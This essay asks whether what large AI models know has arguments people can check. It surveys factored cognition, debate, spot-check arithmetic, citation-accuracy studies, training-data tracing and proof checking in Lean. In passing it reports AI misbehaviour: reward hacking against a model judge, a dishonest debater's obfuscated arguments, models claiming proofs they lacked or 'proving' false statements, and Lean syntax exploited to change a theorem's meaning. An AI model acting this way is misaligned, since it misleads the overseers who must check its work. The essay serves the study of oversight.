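# Do the things large neural models know have justifications that people can check?

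## What it means for a model's answer to have a checkable justification

Large neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and automatic image readers, correctly answer many questions that their users could not answer alone. Researchers in AI safety (the field that studies how to keep capable AI systems under human control) have argued for years about whether people could at least check those answers. The question took its present form in 2020, when Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano wrote in *Debate update* that a substantial proportion of what a model "knows" plausibly has "some long but locally human-understandable argument" for its correctness. "Locally" means that a person could judge each step on its own, even if the argument runs to millions of steps and nobody ever holds all of it in mind.

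In a footnote, Barnes and Christiano identified the claim as the factored cognition hypothesis and added that the argument need not match how the model reached its answer. The model may have used shortcuts that it learnt from data and that no person could follow, but a quite different argument for the same answer could still exist.

### Splitting a question into small ones

The research organisation Ought had been working on factored cognition since at least 2018. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person with fifteen minutes and a computer can answer many questions, but she cannot learn enough of an unfamiliar branch of physics to answer a hard question in it. In the thought experiment, she gets 100 assistants, who are copies of herself with fifteen minutes each and whose answers come back instantly. Each assistant also has 100 assistants, and so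 on down the hierarchy. The third level has a million people, none of whom has to think for more than fifteen minutes or see the whole problem. Ought asks which tasks such a hierarchy could and could not do.

Barnes gave Daniel Filan (2021) an everyday example in *Debate and Imitative Generalization*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Someone wants to know where to go on holiday. One copy of her looks up flight prices, another looks up climates, and a third looks up travel restrictions, and then she combines their answers. Researchers call the unlimited version of this HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Barnes and Christiano treat their hypothesis as roughly the claim that a large HCH tree could compute the model's answer.

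However, a tree of subquestions can exist even if nobody can find it. To find it, the person at the top has to think of a useful way to divide the problem, and so does everyone below her. In a stronger form of the hypothesis, every question has such a tree. Barnes and Christiano claimed only a "substantial proportion," which could still leave out many questions.

### What a model knows, and how

In this discussion, a model knows an answer if it can efficiently find the correct one. The definition doesn't require understanding or the ability to give reasons, so a network that reliably sorts photographs of birds counts as knowing which bird is which.

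Barnes and Christiano cared about this because of the problem of supervising models, which developers train partly on people's ratings of their outputs. When raters can't independently establish the right answer, this training rewards whatever sounds plausible to them. Suppose a model recommends a plan because of a consequence that its supervisors would hate. If they could learn everything the model knows, they would learn of that consequence and could train the model not to make such plans. Barnes told Filan that this much knowledge would be sufficient for the purpose, but that she was less sure it was necessary. It would also not prevent mistakes caused by the model's own ignorance, such as a robot walking off a cliff because it doesn't know what a cliff is.

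The hypothesis is easier to believe for some kinds of knowledge than for others. Barnes and Christiano assumed that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or calculation. The other is learning from data and generalising, as when a bank clerk who has seen thousands of signatures can tell that one is forged. The steps of a calculation more or less supply the argument for its result, but the clerk may have no justification to offer except that she has been right before.

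Barnes described to Filan how a network could end up in the clerk's position. A rule of thumb keeps giving good results during training, so training strengthens it until the model has it as an intuition. The only support for the rule is its performance on the training data. The model could in principle justify the rule by citing that performance, example by example, but an efficient model will have discarded the details.

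*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of what matters in models' knowledge is of this learned sort. The argument starts from the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard abstract computer (perhaps a quantum one) can efficiently simulate any physical machine. It follows that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest instances of certain hard problems. If a system seems to do so, as AlphaFold seems to with the shapes of proteins, it has more likely learned something about the instances that occur in nature.

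*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same thesis. It treats human judgement as a computation too, so a person's way of doing any calculation can be only polynomially slower than the AI's. On this view, some sequence of human-sized steps always exists. But a polynomial slowdown can still be very large. If the human version takes the square of the number of steps, a million steps become a trillion. The post also raises the case in which the human-sized version is as long as the model's entire training data, while the learned shortcut takes a moment.

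If a network is asked whether a signature is forged, someone can check every multiplication it performs and confirm that it outputs "forged" without establishing that the signature is forged. So the thesis guarantees less than it first appears to, and the hypothesis needs evidence from particular kinds of question.

### Justifying an answer and explaining a computation

That replay is an explanation of how the network produced its answer. A justification is an argument that the answer is correct, whether or not the model used it. Either can exist without the other. For example, a model may say that 91 is not prime because its training text contained a list of composite numbers, or because of some statistical regularity that nobody has identified. The justification is that 7 times 13 is 91, which proves the answer correct however the network produced it.

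Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask whether a person can check the content of a language model's explanations. They don't rely on the explanations to show how the model works, because earlier studies they review found that the reasons a model gives for an answer may not reflect the process behind it and can omit factors that biased the answer. They call their goal verifiability without transparency.

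The separation has a drawback, which Barnes and Christiano noticed in human experts. An expert is often entitled to 90% confidence in an answer, but she can much less often write down, in reasonable time, an argument that justifies the same confidence and whose every step a layperson could verify. Her own reasons use concepts that the layperson lacks, and she may trust those concepts from experience. An argument that avoids them can be enormously longer. The length of a justification therefore depends on the judge, the person (or weaker model standing in for one) who has to decide whether a step is right.

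### Four grades of justification

How well a judge can check an argument depends on its length and on how much a single error affects its conclusion. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only where a random search would expose its flaws. A random search would do so if the argument is short, or if its conclusion stands unless many steps are wrong. Including the cases that fail this test, there are four grades of argument, illustrated here with an invented parcel company.

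| Grade | What the judge has to do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Read the whole argument | The price of sending one parcel, with the page of the tariff |
| Spot-checkable | Check a random part of a long argument | Fewer than 500 of the depot's 10,000 parcels lack a label |
| Exhaustive | Check every step of a long argument | All 10,000 parcels have a label |
| Track record | Look at how often the model has been right before | A van's engine will fail this month, judging by its sound |

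An answer's grade depends on which known argument for it is easiest to check. The word "known" matters most for the track-record grade, in the bottom row of the table, because an answer there may have an argument that no one has found yet. For example, an engineer may one day work out which sound precedes which failure, and the forecast would then move up the table.

Exhaustive arguments are common outside mathematics. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official who gained enormous personal power by writing a few phrases into long bills. The legislators who voted for the bills did not notice the phrases. A lawyer has to read all of such a bill to trust it, since phrases like these can be surrounded by innocent clauses.

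A track record is still evidence. If the model has predicted 95 of the last 100 engine failures, with few false alarms, the company has good reason to send the van to the garage. But the record supports the model's forecasts in general and gives no reason specific to this one. It also becomes weaker evidence as soon as the company buys a different make of van.

### What a random check can find

The gap between the spot-checkable and exhaustive grades comes down to simple arithmetic. Let an argument have *N* steps, of which *k* are flawed, and let a judge check *n* of them at random. If the judge recognises every flaw she meets, her chance of finding at least one is about

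1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ.

With 10,000 steps and 100 checks, the chances are these:

| Flawed steps | Chance that 100 checks find one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 500 | 99.4% |

Suppose an inspector checks 100 out of 10,000 parcels at random. If the claim "Fewer than 500 parcels lack a label" is false, at least 500 are unlabelled, and she will almost certainly find one. If she finds none, she can believe the claim. But "All 10,000 parcels have a label" is false if even one parcel is unlabelled, and she would miss that parcel 99 times in 100. To have a 95% chance of finding an unlabelled parcel, she needs to check 59 parcels if 500 are unlabelled and 9,500 if only one is.

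The smallest number of flaws that could make the conclusion false matters more than the total number of steps. A judge can rarely tell by looking how few flaws it would take, and she cannot assume it would take hundreds just because the argument is long. Somebody has to show that the conclusion still holds when parts of the argument contain small errors, a property that later work on debate calls stability.

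Debate is the best-known attempt to improve on random checks. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers and attack each other's case, and a judge usually looks at only one path through the argument, from the main claim down to a step small enough to decide. A debater who knows where the flaw is can lead the judge straight to it, so one human check replaces 10,000. Barnes stressed to Filan that a single transcript proves little, since the losing side may have argued badly. The hope is that a model trained over many debates learns that correct answers win. Some early results are encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which used debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, people corrected their judgements, while weaker language models acting as judges sometimes gained and sometimes lost accuracy. *Debate Training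 Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used mathematics tasks with known answers. When a single model was trained to score well with a model judge, its scores kept rising while its true accuracy soon peaked and fell, and training by debate mitigated the problem. Debate depends on a debater who can find the flaw, but a dishonest debater can sometimes build an obfuscated argument, in which neither side can find it.

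### Judges who make mistakes

The table above also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. If she recognises only half the flaws she sees, her chance of catching an argument with 500 flaws drops from 99.4% to about 92%, which is tolerable. Unfounded objections do more harm. If she wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps, she will reject a flawless argument in 63% of reviews that check 100 steps.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports an early test with people. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false. The expert then supported the claim, true or not, with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each participant saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if all its steps passed.

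The researchers analysed 49 of these argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps each in the fullest version. Participants who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. With the full trees and the most favourable rule for combining estimates, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But the researchers chose that rule after seeing the data, and under another rule accuracy fell to 55%. Participants also disagreed widely about individual steps.

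Under one rule, nine false claims passed, and in eight of those cases the judges had not noticed that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that he was excited about the film's spread, but not that its politics were the reason. He was excited by its artistic treatment of history. Some true claims failed because their support came from a whole passage rather than any one sentence. For example, a long paragraph can make it clear that a critic admires a film without ever saying so.

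This study was small and exploratory, and a claim about a critic's attitude is far vaguer than a line of algebra. Still, the study is some evidence against assuming that short steps are easy to judge. Its arguments had four steps, while the hypothesis allows for arguments with millions.

Zhang and colleagues account for the judge's mistakes in their mathematics. Their example is an organiser checking that a conference schedule has no conflicts. She lists its *J* requirements and checks one at random in each round, so a schedule with a conflict fails a correctly performed check with probability at least 1/*J*. If she performs each check correctly with probability at least *c*, a schedule with a conflict passes a round with probability at most 1 − *c*/*J*. She accepts the schedule after enough consecutive passes to bring the chance of accepting one with a conflict below a level fixed in advance.

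Confirming that a schedule has no conflicts requires checking every requirement, and random checks are an inefficient way to do that. Suppose there are 100 requirements and the checker wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a schedule that has a conflict. If she never makes mistakes, she needs 299 random checks, about three times the length of the list, because independent draws often repeat items. If she is 99% reliable, she needs 302. A conflict-free schedule is then guaranteed only about a 5% chance of passing them all, even if the model answers every query properly, because one slip by the checker may be enough to reject it. She would do better to go through the list once. Random checks save work almost exclusively when a false conclusion requires many flaws.

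Mistaken verdicts can do even more damage when a model learns from them. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems on which a learner makes at most *d* mistakes if its judge is perfect, but *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to *d* times *k*. These are worst cases built for a proof, and it is unknown how often practical training resembles them.

### Coverage, and what to divide by

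Coverage is the share of a model's correct answers, on a stated set of questions, that have a justification of a stated kind. The percentage depends heavily on whether one counts distinct questions, the number of times they are asked, or the value of the decisions based on the answers. Suppose the invented parcel company's model answers 200 different questions correctly. Staff ask it those questions 10,000 times a month and use the replies to make decisions worth $20 million.

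| Grade (all figures invented) | Different questions | Times asked | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 120 | 9,000 | $1 million |
| Spot-checkable | 20 | 300 | $1 million |
| Exhaustive | 30 | 300 | $3 million |
| Track record | 30 | 400 | $15 million |
| Coverage by readable arguments | 60% | 90% | 5% |
| Coverage by readable or spot-checkable arguments | 70% | 93% | 10% |
| Coverage by any known argument | 85% | 96% | 25% |

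All nine percentages describe the same model. The company's press office could truthfully announce that staff can read the full justification for 90% of replies, and its insurer could just as truthfully object that 75% of the money depends on answers with no argument behind them. The count by frequency suits somebody planning how much checking the staff can do in a day, while the last column suits somebody worried about a costly mistake.

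Coverage on test questions probably overstates coverage in use, because researchers usually test models on questions with an answer key, and a key exists only where somebody already had a way to establish the answer. When the justification is a track record, it can be hard even to count the correct answers. The company learns whether a forecast was right by waiting for the engine to fail, and if the garage replaces the engine first, the company may never find out.

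Barnes and Christiano did not say what their "substantial proportion" was a proportion of. In the same post, they wrote that many important decisions cannot rest on arguments small or robust enough to verify by random search. Both statements can be true at once. At the parcel company, most of the model's answers have a known argument, but most of the money depends on answers that have none.

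## Facts recalled from training text

Of the things a model knows, recalled facts ought to be among the easiest to justify. A language model asked which sport George Brett played will probably answer "baseball". Someone who has never heard of Brett can't work that out from his name, but can check it in seconds by finding an encyclopaedia entry that describes him as a baseball player.

She accepts the claim because somebody in a position to know has asserted it, which is an argument from testimony. She can check that the entry exists, that it is about the right George Brett and gives his sport as baseball, and that the encyclopaedia is reliable on such matters. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates much the same questions for the sources that chatbots cite. It argues that a displayed citation often shows only that the source exists, and sometimes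 not even that.

She leaves much unchecked. She hasn't seen Brett play, and she doesn't know where the entry's author got the information. A second encyclopaedia adds little if both authors copied the same newspaper. She could trace the information to old match reports, but almost everyone stops after a step or two, because publications of this kind have usually been right. The argument is short enough to count as readable, but one of its premises is that the encyclopaedia has a good track record. At least that record doesn't depend on which model she asked, and the encyclopaedia has editors, as well as readers who complain about mistakes.

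### Checking the citation

Many chatbots now search the web and attach sources to their answers, which should save readers from having to find sources themselves. Most of these sources exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that eight models with search invented 4.8% of the web addresses they cited. Two "deep research" agents, which search at length and then write a report, invented 10.7%. Other addresses failed to open because a real page had since disappeared. For OpenAI's agent, 10.1% of addresses failed to open, but only 3.5% were invented.

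A harder test is whether the cited page supports the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues built an automated checker, SourceCheckup, and ran it on seven models (*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, *Nature Communications*, 2025). Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes how an earlier version worked. That version generated medical questions from Mayo Clinic patient pages, a reference work for doctors and a Reddit forum. It split each model's response into statements and used GPT-4 to compare each statement with the sources. A statement passed if any source in the same response supported it, so a misplaced citation did not count against a model. Physicians also reviewed hundreds of statements, and GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than they agreed with one another.

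The published study used 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses contained something that their sources did not fully support. About 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement, so either the unsupported statements were concentrated in some responses or the responses were very short. If each response had ten statements, each with an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only about 3% of responses would be fully supported.

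In one failure from the earlier version, GPT-4 with search wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all groups, and cited a paper that concluded the opposite. In another, it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for one type of defibrillator and cited a source that discussed only a different type. That source doesn't support the recommendation, but the recommendation might still be correct, and another source might support it.

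Newer models still often cite pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research queries. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of links worked, but the share of citations whose page supported the claim ranged from 24% to 77%. The scoring was strict. A language model judged the citations and failed a claim if the support was absent or uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it. But strict scoring can't explain why scores fell when the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150. GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%.

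When a model quotes a source exactly, a computer can confirm that the quoted words appear there. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave a quotation that passed this check for 97.9% of 658 clinical claims, while the much older GPT-4.1-mini did so for 34.4% of 570. But a model could quote the gambling paper word for word and still misrepresent it.

A page that supports a claim may still be a poor source. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) covers 761,495 citations and rates the source as unsuitable in 27.1% of them. The models that followed their sources most closely were often not the ones that chose suitable sources. A user who checks only that the page matches the claim would not notice that the source is unsuitable.

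### When a citation fails but a source exists

A failed citation shows only that the cited page does not support the claim. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) also checked other pages for support. They collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 prompts directly to the companies' models. They split the responses that used web search into single claims and had a model look for support for each one, first in the page cited for the claim, then in the other pages cited in the response, and finally in pages the search had returned but the response had not cited. Human annotators agreed with 93% of a sample of the model's verdicts.

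The attached citation supported only 30–46% of claims. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% were supported only by pages that the search found but the response didn't cite. At least roughly 15–20% of claims had no support in anything the search retrieved. So a user who checks only the attached link and rejects claims it doesn't support will reject many for which the model had already found a source.

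A claim may have a source even if the search retrieved nothing that supports it. ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 web addresses per prompt and DeepSeek's about 14, and a supporting passage may be in a printed book or behind a newspaper's paywall. However, some of these claims probably lack a source because they are false. ChatGPT's claims with no retrieved support received an average factuality rating of 2.84 out of 5, against 3.47 for claims that the attached citation supported. A language model produced the ratings and they are rough, but the difference is in the expected direction.

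### Matching an answer to the training text

To show that a model's answer has no source, someone would have to search everything the model could have learnt from. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, because the developers keep the training data private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches all 3.2 billion documents, which contain 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

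OLMoTrace looks for exact matches between a model's response and its training text. Its index lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow, so the tool can find a phrase as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. From each point in the response, it finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the training text, then discards runs that lie inside longer ones. It keeps the matches that are long and contain unusual words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by their relevance to the conversation. This takes about four and a half seconds for a typical response.

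In one demonstration, OLMo wrote, "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found those words in the training data. A user can open the matching document, read the surrounding text and usually find the address of the original web page. If the page is reliable and its author isn't quoting the sentence to deny it, she can then argue from testimony that the claim is true. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match by itself as supporting evidence.

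They also warn against treating a match as the cause of the answer. The model may have learnt the date from hundreds of other pages, many worded differently, and might have given the same answer without training on the matching ones. In another of their demonstrations, OLMo correctly answered that there are 210 ways to choose four things out of ten, and its whole line of working appears word for word in its training data. OLMo could have produced that line by copying it or by having learnt to calculate.

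The absence of a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code in which researchers had renamed the variables. Each new name broke the exact match, and on passages longer than 15 tokens OLMoTrace did far worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first. Paraphrasing a fact would presumably break the match too.

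Researchers can establish which documents caused a model to know a fact only by intervening, for example by retraining the model without those documents. Retraining on trillions of tokens takes too much computation to do routinely. *TRAK* (2023) uses a smaller benchmark for fact tracing, the search for the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. Researchers train an existing model further on a set of abstracts and keep only the facts it gets right afterwards but not before, so the new abstracts are very likely responsible. But the benchmark treats the abstracts that express a fact as the correct answers, which assumes that a model learns a fact from the texts that state it.

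A model's citations are no better as a guide to what caused its statements. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss looked inside a model with search and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the statement's source. Brett's entry in the encyclopaedia still justifies the answer "baseball", even if the model learned it from a forum for card collectors.

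### Facts that no single document states

Some of what a model has absorbed from text may not be written down anywhere. For example, a model might answer that a first reminder about an unpaid bill is usually polite. Perhaps no one has ever written that sentence, and the model's support for it is spread over thousands of letters, none of which contains the generalization. Similarly, its support for the typical price of a second-hand piano may be spread over many adverts.

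A person can justify such a claim by sampling. If she draws 100 first reminders at random and 80 are polite, the true share is probably between 72% and 88%. People can spot-check this argument, and in one respect it is stronger than the argument about Brett, because it doesn't depend on any one author's honesty.

Drawing a representative sample is difficult. A search engine doesn't return random pages. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, ten websites supplied 21% of ChatGPT's search results and 32% of Grok's. Piano adverts list asking prices, so even a perfect sample of them would mislead anyone who wanted to know what buyers pay. Sampling OLMo's training data would avoid the search engine, but it would only establish what is usual in text that people put online. Sampling also helps only if somebody can read the samples, so claims about a language that no person understands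 may be supported only by patterns in the data.

Models tend to overstate the general conclusions they draw from many documents. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on research questions that required several sources. For each conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched them for evidence against the conclusion or limits on it. A judge model then compared the conclusion with both sets of evidence. On every dataset, at least 22% of each system's conclusions were materially stronger than the evidence allowed. For Gemini Deep Research, the figure was 85–93%.

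One report concluded that one way of generating images looked more promising than its main rival. Two of the cited papers supported this, but those papers and a third also contained results that limited or contradicted it. Someone who opened a cited paper and looked for support, as she would to check Brett's sport, would have found it and stopped. Checking a claim about what is typical or generally better also requires looking for evidence against it. These systems were summarising documents they had just retrieved, and nobody has shown that conclusions absorbed during training are any better calibrated.

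### The lookup inside the network

It is easy to justify a claim about which sport an athlete plays, but that justification doesn't explain how a network recalls the sport. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda tried to work out how Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They used 1,500 athletes as examples.

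The team located the lookup within the network, which processes text in layers. Two early layers combine the first name and surname, and five more turn the combination into a list of numbers from which a simple formula can extract the sport. This extracted part of the model was right 86% of the time on a filtered set of names. But the team could not explain how those five layers, which have about 50,000 artificial neurons in total, turned a name into a sport.

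One hypothesis was that the earlier layers scramble each name into a unique code and the later layers look the code up. If so, the sport should be unreadable from the codes halfway through. Instead, it became steadily easier to read from one layer to the next, so the strict version of the hypothesis was false. After six or seven months of full-time work, the team largely gave up. They suspected that there was little to find, because knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help in remembering that Brett played baseball, and nothing pushes a network to memorise such pairs in an orderly way. They had more hope of tracing the computations that models build on top of recalled facts. They also acknowledged that 1,500 facts were few for a study of 50,000 neurons, and they did not rule out that somebody else would succeed.

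Later work has added detail but has not supplied the missing account. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms that each add some weight to the right answer. If so, a complete explanation of one recalled fact would describe a sum of contributions rather than a single path. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, still called the mechanisms unclear, and instead constructed layers that store chosen facts. Their work shows how a network could store facts, but a trained network may do it quite differently.

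### How many correct answers have a source

For arbitrary facts like Brett's sport, there is reason to expect that nearly every answer a model knows has a source. The model can't infer the sport from the name, so if it is reliably right about such athletes, some text must have contained the information. Reliability matters here because a model that guessed among three sports would be right a third of the time without any source. Even if a source existed, people may not be able to check it, because the text may have vanished from the web since training or always been private. Nobody has measured how many of these answers have a source.

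Most studies of citations count true and false claims together, so they don't measure coverage. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) comes closer, since it separates current answers from stale ones. When models with search gave a current answer, 688 of 694 citations (99%) were faithful to the source, compared with only 6 of 33 when the answer was out of date. But the 99% is a share of citations, so it leaves out correct answers that had none.

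In longer responses, at most roughly 80–85% of claims have support in some retrieved page, according to figures from Amani and colleagues. The share is probably a little higher among true claims. For example, if 80 out of 100 claims have such support, and 72 of those 80 and 12 of the other 20 are true, then 72 of the 84 true claims, or 86%, have a source. The real figures cover only claims in responses that used web search, which the four chatbots did in fewer than 6% of the donated exchanges, so they exclude what the chatbots answered from memory in the rest.

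## Mathematical answers and their proofs

Someone who doubts a mathematical answer can ask for a proof and check it herself, whoever wrote it, instead of trusting an encyclopaedia. Researchers can also grade the answer and the argument for it separately, so mathematics offers the most direct measurements of how often a model's correct answer comes with a valid argument.

### Grading the answer and grading the steps

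A model asked for the largest number *C* such that *a* + *b* ≥ *C*√(*ab*) for all positive *a* and *b* could try a few pairs. The ratio of *a* + *b* to √(*ab*) is 2 for 1 and 1, 2.5 for 1 and 4, and about 3.3 for 1 and 9. The smallest of these is 2, so the model would answer 2, which is correct, but it would have checked only three of infinitely many pairs.

The difference *a* + *b* − 2√(*ab*) equals (√*a* − √*b*)², which is never negative, so 2 works for every pair. When *a* = *b*, *a* + *b* equals 2√(*ab*), so no larger number works.

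Final-answer grading compares the "2" with an answer key, so both solutions get full marks. Many tests of models use this method because a computer can do it instantly. Step-by-step grading also checks the derivation, so the solution that tried three pairs fails.

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) graded both the final answer and the reasoning of each solution. They commissioned 200 new problems about inequalities from people who had competed at the level of olympiad medallists. About half the problems asked for a constant like *C*, and the rest asked how two expressions compare. The team gave the problems to 29 models and used language models as judges. One judge checked the final answer, and four others each looked for one kind of fault in the reasoning: a general conclusion drawn from a few examples, a missing step, a rounded number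 where the argument needed an exact one, or a mistake in arithmetic. A solution counted as sound only if it passed all five judges.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Share of right answers with sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% | 6.0% | 86% |
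| Average of all 29 | 43.0% | 5.0% | 12% |

The last column divides the third by the second, giving the share of each model's correct answers that it supported with a sound solution. Grok 3 mini gave more correct answers than o3, but o3 produced more than three times as many sound solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 86% is based on only 14 correct answers. The researchers limited responses to 10,000 tokens, which probably cut off many of its solutions, since it did better when they raised the limit.

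On solutions that people had already labelled, the judges agreed with those labels 91% of the time on average, but the judge for arithmetic agreed only 71%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, though an error of that size could hardly explain a fall from 71.5% to 6%.

People presumably had an argument for every correct answer, even when the model's own argument failed, because a separate group of experts had to agree unanimously that each problem was solvable and its answer correct. Known arguments therefore covered close to 100% of the correct answers, while the models' own arguments covered about 12%. Some of the models' arguments may also have been easy to repair. The most common fault was missing steps, found in 85% of solutions on average, and a mathematician can sometimes supply a missing step in a minute. But 60% of solutions drew a conclusion from a few examples, and such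 a conclusion usually has to be argued again from the beginning.

### Olympiad proofs in 2025 and 2026

Many olympiad problems ask for a proof of a given statement, so there is no answer to guess. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad to 11 models, four times each. Two graders marked each solution out of 7, so the maximum score for the six problems was 42. All the graders had been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. The best model averaged 12.6 points, and seven of the 11 averaged 2 or fewer.

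Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed that they had. The main exceptions were two attempts in which o3 conceded that it couldn't give a rigorous solution. Petrov and colleagues traced some of the models' odd behavior to training that rewards a clearly marked final answer. On one problem, QwQ worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions, but boxed only the number 2 as its final answer.

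The best models have since closed this gap, at least on contest problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the group that runs the MathArena tests, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 olympiad and GPT-5.4 scored 95%. Other models were well behind, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 47%. Three language models graded the solutions, and people then reviewed all of them. The official jury of the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, also marked solutions that it knew came from models. The best set earned 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

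Models have also become better graders. In 2025, o3-mini gave 19.5 points to a set of its own solutions that people had given 0.9. In 2026, GPT-5.4's marks for three models were all within one percentage point of the human marks, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own solutions 59% when people gave them 47%.

But the statements that an olympiad asks contestants to prove are true, while a statement that comes up in research may be false. *Beyond Benchmarks* also tested models on false statements. The researchers altered results from the abstracts of recent papers so that they contradicted the originals, then asked for proofs. A model passed if it identified the statement as false or reported that it couldn't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38%, and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. GPT-5.4 had scored 95% on the olympiad, yet it offered proofs of most of the false statements. Outside a contest,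 a proof written by a model is therefore weak evidence that the statement is true until a person or a program has checked the steps.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A Lean proof breaks down into small inferences, each of which must follow from what came before by one of a fixed set of rules. A small program called the kernel checks every inference and rejects the proof if one fails. A user doesn't need to trust the proof's author or the much larger software that helped write it.

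Here is a proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even:

```
theorem odd_plus_odd (a b k m : Nat) (ha : a = 2*k + 1) (hb : b = 2*m + 1) :
    ∃ n : Nat, a + b = 2 * n := by
  refine ⟨k + m + 1, ?_⟩
  omega
```

The first two lines are the statement that if *a* and *b* are each one more than twice a whole number, and so odd, then *a* + *b* is twice some whole number *n*. `Nat` is Lean's name for the whole numbers from 0 upwards. The last two lines are the proof. The line beginning `refine` supplies *k* + *m* + 1 as the value of *n*. `omega` calls a procedure for whole-number arithmetic, which works out that (2*k* + 1) + (2*m* + 1) equals 2(*k* + *m* + 1) and gives the kernel the detailed inferences to check.

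Suppose someone had written `Rat`, Lean's name for fractions, after the *n* in the second line. The theorem would then be that *a* + *b* is twice some fraction, which is true of every number. For example, 7 is twice 3.5. Lean would accept a proof that takes half of *a* + *b*, and the name `odd_plus_odd` would stay the same. Someone could get Lean to accept a theorem called `odd_plus_even` in the same way, although an odd number plus an even number is never even. In both cases the kernel would have correctly checked a true theorem, but not the one its author meant.

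So people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. That takes a minute in this example, but a statement in research mathematics may depend on dozens of definitions, and an error in any of them can change its meaning. *Beyond Benchmarks* had a human expert check every formal statement in its test of Lean proofs, and used a separate tool to stop models from exploiting Lean's syntax to change a statement's meaning.

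Even so, Lean can save a lot of reading. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, they fill 249 pages, and each comes with a Lean proof. A reader who only wants to know whether the results are true can skip those pages and study the formal statements and the definitions they use.

However, formal proofs are hard to produce. *Beyond Benchmarks* asked models for Lean proofs of 41 results from new research papers, and GPT-5.5 proved seven of them (17%). On a different set of research questions that required only a final answer, it got 74% right. The comparison is loose because the problems differ, but it suggests that in the spring of 2026 a model could answer many more research questions correctly than it could support with formal proofs. A single problem in the Lean test could require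 thousands of lines of code, often about objects that nobody had yet defined in Lean.

A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof published with it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof as its solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two proofs and found that their arguments differ. At one point, the paper relies on a published result that the Lean proof doesn't use, and the two split up the same expression in different ways.

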